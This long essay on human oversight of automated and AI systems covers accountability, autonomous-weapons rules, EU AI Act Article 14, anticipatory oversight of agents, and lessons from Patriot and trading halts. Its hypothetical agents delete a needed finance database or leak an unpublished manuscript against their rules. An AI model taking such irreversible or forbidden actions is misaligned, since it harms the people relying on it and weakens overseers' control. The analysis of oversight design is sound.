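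This also affects how useful an observer's emergency off-switch is. The switch is a good safeguard while the migration agent is copying, but it could make things worse halfway through a transfer. The company can test this in advance by running the agent on a copy of its systems, halting it at random points and checking what it leaves behind. It should also leave the agent halted for a few hours each time, since the person who has to take over may be asleep.

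## Reserving decisions for reasons of responsibility and law

Waymo's record supports handing a job to a machine that does it more safely than people do. Some people accept this evidence but still want humans to make certain decisions, above all decisions to kill or to use state power. They argue that a decision can wrong someone even when the process behind it makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

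### Someone has to answer for it

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against weapons that choose their own targets, on the grounds that nobody could fairly take responsibility for what they did. A general version of the argument covers other serious decisions too:

1. When a decision wrongly kills or badly harms someone, a person must be answerable for it.
2. A machine cannot be answerable, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
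3. If the machine chose for itself, its designers and users neither controlled nor foresaw the choice, so blaming them would be unfair.
4. So a human must make the decision.

A person who is answerable for a decision can be punished for it, and must also explain it to the people it harmed and try to put things right. If a mistaken strike kills someone, a person owes the family that explanation and an attempt to make amends, and giving them the system's scores would not be enough.

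The weak point in this argument is the claim that blaming designers and users would be unfair. They can't foresee each decision, but they know the system will make some bad ones, and they choose to build or use it anyway. A company that sells faulty brakes has to answer for the crashes, even though nobody there chose to cause them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a similar view of AI agents, in which people are answerable, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. If that is right, a person can still answer for a decision that a machine made.

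Insisting on a human decision may also lead to more deaths. Suppose that strikes decided by humans kill ten civilians by mistake in every 1,000, and automated strikes kill four. Keeping the human decision would then mean six more deaths per 1,000 strikes, though it would be clearer whom to blame for the ten. An army could investigate the deaths and compensate the families under either arrangement. These numbers are invented, and armed forces publish nothing comparable to Waymo's mileage record that would show which process makes fewer mistakes.

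Supporters of reserving decisions for humans sometimes reply that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. That may be true, but it is a prediction about error rates. If it holds, the process with humans will be more accurate, and accuracy alone will be reason enough to keep them.

### When the human only takes the blame

Putting a human at the point of decision makes it easy to find somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger of this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* when they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

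One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system had signaled the valve to close. They then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. Many accounts blamed operator error. The operators did make the decision, but the control room instruments had misled them about the state of the plant.

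The engineer who approves the deletion of the finance database is in a similar position. The company can show that the engineer signed off, but the agent chose every fact the engineer saw.

Uber's operator in Tempe is a harder case. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already decided that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. She had real control and failed to use it, because she could have watched the road and didn't. But other people chose to delay the car's braking, switch off Volvo's emergency system and cut the crew from two people to one. She deserved blame, but she also took some that arguably belonged to them.

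Some rules reserve decisions for humans so that someone is answerable, but fail by that standard because they create "moral crumple zones", where people are blamed for outcomes they had little control over. A person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the evidence, time and authority to decide otherwise. If a company can't give its engineer these things, it should instead hold the manager who set up the arrangement answerable.

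### Tracking and tracing

What kind of control would be enough? Campaigners and diplomats working on autonomous weapons have long asked for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their account has two conditions, which Baum and colleagues restate for AI agents:

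- *Tracking* means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If their reasons were different, the system would act differently.
- *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

An arrangement can meet either condition without the other. If the engineer knows the database agent thoroughly, including that it reads only a few months of logs, and accepts responsibility for running it, the arrangement satisfies tracing. But it fails tracking, because the agent doesn't respond to the company's reason for keeping a database, which is that somebody needs it. The agent would delete the finance records whether or not the finance team needed them, since a yearly need doesn't show up in the logs it reads.

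Now suppose the company buys a better agent, which checks calendars and invoices and asks each team what it uses. It keeps the finance team's records for as long as the team needs them and then deletes them, so it tracks the company's reasons. But the employee who installed it has left, nobody else knows its limits, and its makers can't explain how it would treat an unfamiliar kind of record. When it makes a mistake, no one can answer for it, so the arrangement fails tracing.

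Tracking also requires somebody to decide which reasons count. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that responds perfectly to each reason to slow down, merge or give way, but does not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The database agent has the same problem if it tracks the engineer's immediate wish to cut storage costs but not the company's wider interest in being able to do its accounts.

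Neither condition requires a human to make or even see each decision, so an agent that runs by itself could satisfy both. Both could fail even when a person approves every action, if that person would say yes whatever the facts were and doesn't understand the system well enough to answer for it. On this account, meaningful human control depends on the whole arrangement of people and software, so it supports rules that reserve the final choice for humans less than its name suggests.

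### Being killed by a machine

Some critics would object to a machine that kills people even if it met both conditions. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised the worry in a 2013 report that such weapons would violate human dignity. The argument concerns the person who dies:

1. To kill someone without wronging them, somebody must consider them as a person and judge that there is enough reason for their death.
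2. A machine can match a person to a description of a target, but it cannot grasp what it means to end a life.
3. So a machine that decides to kill wrongs the person it kills, even if that person is a lawful target whom a soldier would have killed too.

A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can decide not to, perhaps because the enemy is asleep or running away. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a more formal version of this discretion in British targeting doctrine, where a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a local community against the troops who depend on it for intelligence. No fixed rule settles whether to strike in such cases, and software that identified targets perfectly would not settle it either.

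Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments will stay human. His reasons are mostly strategic, so many of them might not apply to a machine that predicted the political effects of a strike well, and only the argument from dignity would still rule it out.

The hardest reply to answer is that if a machine misidentifies fewer people, banning it will lead to the deaths of civilians who would otherwise have lived, and those civilians have dignity too. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because they do not act from fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. Someone living next to a military base would presumably prefer whichever process is less likely to hit their house, whether or not anyone thinks about them beforehand.

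If the argument is right, much ordinary human warfare is also wrong. Artillery crews shell a position without considering the individuals in it. The analyst in Airwars' story has three minutes to confirm that a man belongs to the opposing army, which leaves little time to consider him as a person. Defenders of the argument can accept this and ask armies to do better, but they are then asking for much more than human approval of an attack.

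The remaining argument supports having a person seriously consider whether to kill a particular human being when there is time to do so. It has less force for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because nobody is inside the missiles. It gives no support to hurried approval, which takes the decision from the machine without anyone seriously considering whether to kill the target.

### Decisions that people must be able to contest

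Public authorities raise a different problem, because they can force people to accept their decisions:

1. A public authority may imprison people, take their money or refuse them benefits only if they can contest the decision.
2. To contest it, they need reasons that they can challenge and an official who can change the result.
3. A machine's output provides neither.
4. So an official must make the decision.

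Robodebt shows what can happen when people lack this chance. Australians who received a wrong debt notice often had to find payslips from years earlier to prove they owed nothing.

A person can contest a decision after a machine has made it. A tax office could have software calculate every bill, publish the software's rules, and have officials hear complaints. The result might be easier to challenge than an official's hunch, since a taxpayer could point to the wrong figure and ask for a new calculation. On this view, the authority should reserve appeals for humans but can automate the original decision.

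Appeals protect only the people who make them. If software wrongly stops the benefits of 1,000 people and 100 appeal successfully, the other 900 remain without benefits, and they may well include those with the least time, money or confidence. Having an official make the original decision would help them only if the official does more than approve the software's recommendation.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows some of these decisions, it gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the result. Having a clerk sign every decision doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because the automated step before the signature can itself count as a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice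 ruled that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Appeals also don't settle who writes the rules. A benefits office that pursues fraud has to decide how many honest claimants it will risk cutting off for each cheat it catches. More accurate software reduces both wrongful cutoffs and missed fraud, but it doesn't give anyone the right to decide how many of one to accept to prevent the other. In a democracy, that right belongs to people whom voters can remove.

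### What the weapons rules reserve

Laws and policies on human control draw on all these arguments, often without giving any of them priority, so the effect of each one depends on its wording. A useful test is whether an uninformed approval would satisfy it, such as when an officer approves a strike after seeing only the machine's own account of the target, with no evidence that could reveal a mistake.

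The main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or specify which steps of the kill chain require that judgment. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that the right level varies with the situation and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander might exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

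So the directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike, even without being informed about it. It has other safeguards, including testing, a senior review before the military develops or fields certain autonomous weapons, and a requirement that the people who use them take appropriate care and follow the law of war. These may prevent more harm than such approval would, but they don't guarantee that a human judges any particular target.

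The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, took a stricter position in 2021 on weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. These weapons perform both choice and execution. The Committee wants states to ban them if their effects are too unpredictable or if they target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

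The UN talks use a similar definition. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of an international agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Unlike the Red Cross wording, this explicitly includes identifying the target, which is part of perception. The experts agreed on the wording only provisionally, pending agreement on the whole text.

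On a literal reading of both definitions, a weapon that finds and selects a target but waits for an officer to press a button is not autonomous, because a human has intervened. Even an uninformed approval would therefore exempt the weapon from the restrictions. Negotiators could close this gap by specifying what the human must know. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that don't allow meaningful human control or the talks' own alternative, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Either phrase might rule out an uninformed approval, depending on how states define it.

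By August 2026, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons from the experts' text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). In November, a conference of 128 states agreed to spend the next two years drafting an instrument, but not the binding ban that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The United States and Russia, which have the technology, are reluctant to accept a binding agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

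Existing law requires more of the officer than any of these texts do. According to Just Security, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined that agreement, but lawyers widely regard the duty as binding on every state. The duty concerns what officers perceive rather than what they choose, and an officer who approved a target uninformed would breach it whenever a better check was feasible. It applies whether a person, a database or an AI system proposed the target.

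The Minab strike shows how hard the duty is to enforce. According to Just Security, a war crimes prosecution is unlikely to succeed, because prosecutors would have to prove that somebody intended to hit a civilian building. A military charge of dereliction of duty doesn't require intent, but prosecutors would still need to tie the failure to a particular person. Legal review wouldn't have helped, because a lawyer working from the same outdated classification would have seen a lawful target. Although humans made the decisions, it may be impossible to hold any of them responsible in court.

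### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems. Article 14 applies to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes many systems for hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
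- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns whether people can see what a system is doing and take over from it, rather than whether they approve its decisions. If an employment office's software showed advisers a score but hid everything they needed to interpret it, the software would probably fail Article 14, even if an adviser approved every decision. The FDA's criteria for clinical software are similar in this respect.

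But Article 14 mostly governs what a person is able to do. An adviser might have all the necessary information on the screen and approve without reading it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This makes approval without reading less likely, but it doesn't measure whether overseers catch mistakes.

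The article is strictest about remotely identifying people by their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, though the law allows some exceptions for police and border authorities. An uninformed approval would clearly not meet this requirement. The two checks aren't always independent, however, because both people may compare the same two blurred photographs.

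Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it. Under that agreement, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026). The narrower version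 might not require a human for a strike on a single building, which involves a military decision but which few people would call a major operation.

Bessent's account was spoken, and the Reuters report quotes no written text of the agreement. China's published account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. The written understandings from the leaders' September summit, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents but contain nothing about human control.

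An earlier agreement, between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, was narrower and firmer. It affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. That agreement covered a single, easily recognised decision, whereas the Shenzhen agreement could cover thousands of decisions a day, and neither government has explained how it would work.

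| Rule or statement | What it keeps for humans | Would an uninformed approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Judgment over the use of force, at no fixed step | Possibly, and it may not require approval of each strike |
| Red Cross position | Choice and execution | It might take the weapon outside the definition |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Part of perception, choice and execution | It might take the weapon outside the definition |
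| Duty to verify targets | Perception | No, if a better check was feasible |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop | Not if the system hides what the person needs |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Involvement | Yes |
| China's account of Shenzhen | Control of AI in general | Unclear, because it specifies no function |

### Governing a society and completing a task

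The leaders of AI companies had a similar argument that month, and they too used "control" without always saying what humans would do. On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive far less once the evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer, and that the same reasoning should apply when AI becomes better at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

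Executives at rival companies had been speaking against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people to keep "agency over the future".

Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei favoured handing decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said that there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

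Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*) and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes even if it could decide more efficiently. He thought that more automation of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software would often be desirable and would save many lives. But he also thought that companies might need to limit automation where it threatened jobs too quickly or let AI build more powerful AI with too little supervision.

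Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. Amodei and Altman do seem to agree on governing, since Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei complained that other executives repeat phrases like "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Any AI company, including Amodei's own, can fairly be judged by whether it does anything different in its products.

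The distinction between governing and completing a task fits the arguments well. The case for accuracy is strongest when everyone agrees on the goal, such as not hitting pedestrians, while the case for human authority is strongest when people disagree about the goal and somebody has to decide for all of them.

However, none of Amodei's three examples is a decision that a state imposes on someone, and such decisions are the hardest to classify. Sorting one job seeker into a category of support is a task that software could complete entirely. If the same software sorts every job seeker in the country, and determines how to treat cases that its instructions don't cover, it is also making employment policy. An office that automates the sorting would need software that can identify those cases, and would have to send them back to officials with the authority to make the policy.

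## Reserving the limits set beforehand and the review afterwards

Officials who make the policy and let software sort job seekers do their work before the software runs and after it finishes. Some researchers want people to supervise AI agents the same way when the agents take many small steps. A person would set limits in advance and review the results, without approving or watching each step.

The idea comes from research on *supervisory control*, in which a person directs an automatic system instead of doing the work by hand. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who helped create both the ten-level scale and the four-function model, also broke down the supervisor's own job. Baum and colleagues use a version with five functions, which apply to the database agent like this:

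- *Plan.* The engineer decides what the clean-up should achieve and which databases it covers.
- *Teach.* The engineer gives the agent its instructions and settings.
- *Monitor.* The engineer watches for mistakes while the agent works.
- *Intervene.* The engineer stops or corrects the agent.
- *Learn.* The engineer uses what happened to improve the next clean-up.

In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) listed six functions because he treated discovering that the machine had failed or finished as a separate function.

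Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

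If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.

Planning and teaching don't have these difficulties, because the engineer can spend an afternoon on a hard question before the agent starts. Learning can also wait until the engineer has time. Baum and colleagues therefore want to move most of the human's effort to planning, teaching and learning.

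### Writing an agenda

Their proposal, from September 2026, is called *anticipatory oversight*. Their main example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she approved every item, she would do much of the work she wanted to delegate. Periodically reviewing overall patterns would take less time, but wouldn't give her enough detail to know whether the agent was respecting her commitments.

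Suppose her students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, after collaborators and journalists have booked the time. The agent has a good reason for each refusal, but by the end of the week it has turned away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. If she had approved each refusal herself, she might still have missed the problem, because it appears only when somebody looks at all the refusals together.

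Anticipatory oversight would work like this:

1. The researcher writes an *agenda*. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, and which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case. It also includes *escalation conditions*, the circumstances in which the agent must hand a decision back to her.
2. The agent works within the agenda. Its training should make it respond to her reasons, while separate software blocks forbidden actions and enforces the escalation conditions.
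3. She inspects what the agent did, looking for patterns as well as individual mistakes.
4. She revises the agenda, and the cycle starts again.

The agenda needs to include reasons because a sensible rule can have exceptions that nobody listed. The researcher may be happy for the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, but not one from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. Managers already delegate to people by setting goals and judging the results, but employees learn what the organisation cares about from colleagues and can ask when something is unclear. The researcher can't count on an agent to pick up her priorities this way, so she has to write down far more of them.

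She won't think of everything the first time. After seeing students refused for a week, she might realise that she cares more about supervision than her agenda suggests, and add that students take priority over journalists. Baum and colleagues expect much of an agenda to develop this way, as inspection reveals commitments that people hadn't thought to state.

Escalation conditions restore human consent, but only in cases the researcher chose beforehand. The agent might have to ask when it is uncertain, the case is unfamiliar, the stakes are high, or its behaviour has gradually drifted.

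Some of these conditions are much easier to enforce than others. The database agent was confident that the finance records were unused, so a rule to ask when uncertain would not have saved them. A better rule would be to stop if the access logs cover less than a full year. An ordinary program can check that without relying on the agent's judgment. The engineer would need to step in only once, to find longer logs for the whole clean-up.

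### Four ways it can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure by where in the cycle something goes wrong. The table gives an example of each for the secretary agent. The translation example is invented.

| Failure | Example | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| *Specification*: the agenda is incomplete or wrong | The researcher doesn't mention her duty to students | The researcher |
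| *Translation*: the system can't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | She puts students first unless a grant deadline is near, but the software accepts only a fixed ranking | The agent's provider |
| *Compliance*: the agent doesn't follow the agenda | The agent sends out an unpublished manuscript despite a rule against it | The provider |
| *Inspection*: nobody properly compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The log lists the refused students, but she doesn't read it | The researcher, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

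These categories help people decide what to fix. A clearer agenda won't help if the agent ignores it, and a more obedient agent will keep refusing students if nobody has told it that students matter. More than one party can also be fully answerable for the same harm, so the provider's fault doesn't excuse the researcher.

Deleting the finance database would be a specification failure, because nobody told the agent that a database people open once a year still counts as in use. Inspection would eventually reveal the gap, and the engineer could fix the agenda. But if the deletion was permanent, the correction would protect only other databases.

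The main weakness of relying on limits and later review is that people often discover what the limits should have been by seeing the harm that the old ones allowed. That is acceptable when the first mistake is easy to fix, as when the researcher can rebook a student's meeting, but much less so when a manuscript leaks. For actions that can't be undone, the company still needs a safeguard that works the first time, such as a delay or a check by someone who knows what the data are for.

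### Whether the control is real

Anticipatory oversight could produce paperwork without controlling the agent. A company could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the reports without changing what the agent does.

Baum and colleagues concede that their requirements don't prevent the illusion of oversight, but argue that they make empty oversight easier to recognise. An agenda that gives reasons looks different from a compliance checklist, and an inspector who studies patterns of behaviour does more than confirm that records exist. The person in charge also has to answer for harm whether or not they completed the paperwork.

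The company could test whether these controls work. It could change one item in the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, then plant a few breaches in the log and count how many the inspector finds. If the agent behaves the same under a different agenda, or the inspector finds none of the planted breaches, the company has documented its control over the agent but doesn't actually have it.

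Another objection is that inspection takes too much work. If the secretary agent handles 40 items an hour for 40 hours a week, spending 15 seconds on each of those 1,600 items would take the researcher nearly seven hours a week. She needs software to group the items and count things like refusals by type of person. This software should be separate from the agent so that she doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

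Baum and colleagues agree that an unsupported person would fail at this, and say employers must provide the time and tools. They add that the people affected need a recognised right to complain and the means to use it. A student who has lost three meetings may notice the problem well before the researcher does.

A third objection concerns luck. Two researchers could write equally careful agendas, and only one might meet a case her agenda didn't cover. The reply is that both are answerable for any harm within their roles, but the unlucky one deserves no blame for harm she couldn't reasonably have anticipated. Luck still matters, though, because she has to explain what happened and her colleague doesn't.

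The proposal covers one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't yet cover agents that negotiate with each other, or cases where several people share responsibility for one agent. It is a philosophical account, not an experiment, and its authors leave open whether current systems can meet its requirements. If they can't, the authors think companies should hold off on using such agents for high-risk work.

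### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

People have relied on preset limits in other automated systems for decades, and one especially well-documented failure comes from air defence. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must consent before the system fires. In automatic mode, the operator can only veto, so much of the human judgment has to go into the criteria that people program beforehand.

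During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them as the plane began its descent. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

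A second safeguard also failed. The Patriot battery sent the Tornado a signal that should have triggered an automatic reply identifying it as friendly. The plane didn't reply, probably because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see. The battery also lacked the codes for another identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, and its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

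The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, killing two British airmen, had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They followed the rules of engagement, and the machine also stayed within its limits. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

Commanders then added a human step by keeping batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. Hawley explains how this failed too. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order allowed the battery to fire. The missile it launched found no target where the radar had placed one, and its seeker locked onto a nearby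 US Navy F-18.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every missile.

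A limit that rarely fails can still be dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. But it had so few real targets that these two made up 18% of its engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A database agent could have the same problem. If it scans 100,000 databases and deletes the 100 that meet its criteria, 20 wrong deletions would be 0.02% of the databases scanned but 20% of those deleted.

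The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Air Force had already gone further after the F-18 incident by forbidding Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the rule in effect kept Patriot from being used. He also doubts that a supervisor who lacks thorough training provides much protection. In his experience, officials would claim that a system was under human control even when this meant little more than "having a warm body" at the controls.

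### Trading halts and driving areas

Stock exchanges use limits that give people time to think. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. One cause was an investment firm's program for selling a very large number of stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the share market. The firm had set the program to keep its sales to about 9% of recent trading volume, but had set no limit on price or time. As trading volume rose, the program sold faster.

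One preset limit did work when the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in those futures for five seconds, after which their price began to recover. Some individual shares sold for a cent, but the halt for the whole share market never took effect because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell slightly less.

Regulators and exchanges responded by adding halts for individual shares. Under the current version, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds. The band is calculated from the share's average price over the previous five minutes, so no official has to decide that a price looks wrong.

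These halts have also caused trouble. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times. Some investment funds sold for far less than the shares they held were worth, partly because traders couldn't value a fund while many of its shares weren't trading. Each pause followed the rules, but the rules applied to each share and fund separately.

A driverless car's preset limits, called its operational design domain, can include a mapped area and certain kinds of weather. The company that develops the car usually chooses them, sometimes subject to a regulator's permission, and the car's software enforces them. A boundary on a map is fairly easy to enforce, because the car can track its position and reject a destination outside the area. Weather limits are harder to enforce because fog can form during a journey, and the car then has to detect the change and find somewhere safe to stop.

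Restricting a self-driving car to a set area does not remove the dangers within that area. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian on a route it had driven many times, and a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin, where the company operates.

| System | Who set the limit | What enforced it | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | The US military, through missile criteria and rules of engagement | Software and the crew | A friendly plane that matched the criteria, and a false radar track |
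| Share trading | Exchanges and regulators | Exchange software | In 2010, a fall just short of the threshold; in 2015, the combined effect of many pauses |
| Driverless cars | The developer, sometimes with a regulator | The car's software | Unexpected people and events inside the permitted area |

Most of these were specification failures. The machines enforced the limits they had, but people had chosen limits that didn't cover the danger. Trading halts have an advantage over the other two because a pause of a few minutes usually does little harm and lets people look at what is happening, whereas a Patriot crew can't pause an incoming missile. The database company can pause its agent with almost no disruption, so it can start with tight limits and loosen them later.

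### Letting an agent earn autonomy

AI developers, government institutes and academics who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended relaxing approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable. They also recommended matching human involvement to how risky and reversible each action is.

The proposal makes good use of people's time, since an engineer who has approved hundreds of harmless deletions has probably stopped reading the prompts and could do more good elsewhere. But the agent's clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

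Suppose the database agent completes 300 deletions without an error. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct deletions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the company can rule out only error rates above about 1%. At a 1% error rate, the next 1,000 deletions would include about ten mistakes. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 deletions without an error.

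Even this assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose that one database in 1,000 is like the finance database, that the agent always deletes such databases, and that each loss costs £500,000. The agent would still have a 74% chance of meeting none of them in 300 deletions and keeping a perfect record, even though its expected loss would be £500 per deletion, far more than five minutes of an engineer's time costs.

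The record may also contain mistakes that nobody has found. If the agent deleted the finance database by mistake in June and nobody noticed until the following spring, the company would count the deletion as a success until then.

Patriot had a reassuring record too. The Army first used its automatic mode against ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and shot down no friendly aircraft with it. Despite reports of close calls, Hawley says the Army became complacent and trusted the automatic mode too much. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automation in air defence, and an investigator later told him it had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

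Track records are most useful when errors do little harm, happen often enough to count and show up quickly. The company could reasonably stop requiring approval for each move to cheaper storage after a few hundred good ones, since the engineer can reverse any mistake. It should keep a separate record for each kind of action, so that the agent isn't allowed to delete files just because it has archived them well. It should also start a new record when the agent gets a new model or begins work on unfamiliar systems, and keep checking a random sample of actions after it relaxes the rules.

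Permanent deletion should need approval based on an independent check, however good the record is, at least until the agent has been through several annual accounts.

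## How reserved functions erode under speed pressure

A company can keep a rule like that unchanged for years and still lose the check it requires. If the agent proposes more deletions each month and the company still has one engineer to review them, each check gets shorter, until the engineer is back to reading the agent's summary.

Speed puts two kinds of pressure on reviewers, and they need different remedies. *Throughput pressure* means more decisions arrive than the available reviewers can examine. *Latency pressure* means a single decision must be made faster than a human can make it.

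If 1,000 databases each need a five-minute check, a company can hire a second engineer, or check only a sample if mistakes are easy to repair. But if an intruder will finish copying the customer records in 40 seconds, ten more engineers won't help, because each would need several minutes to work out what is happening. The company has to decide how to respond beforehand, for example by letting its agent disconnect the affected computer without asking.

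### A thousand targets in a day

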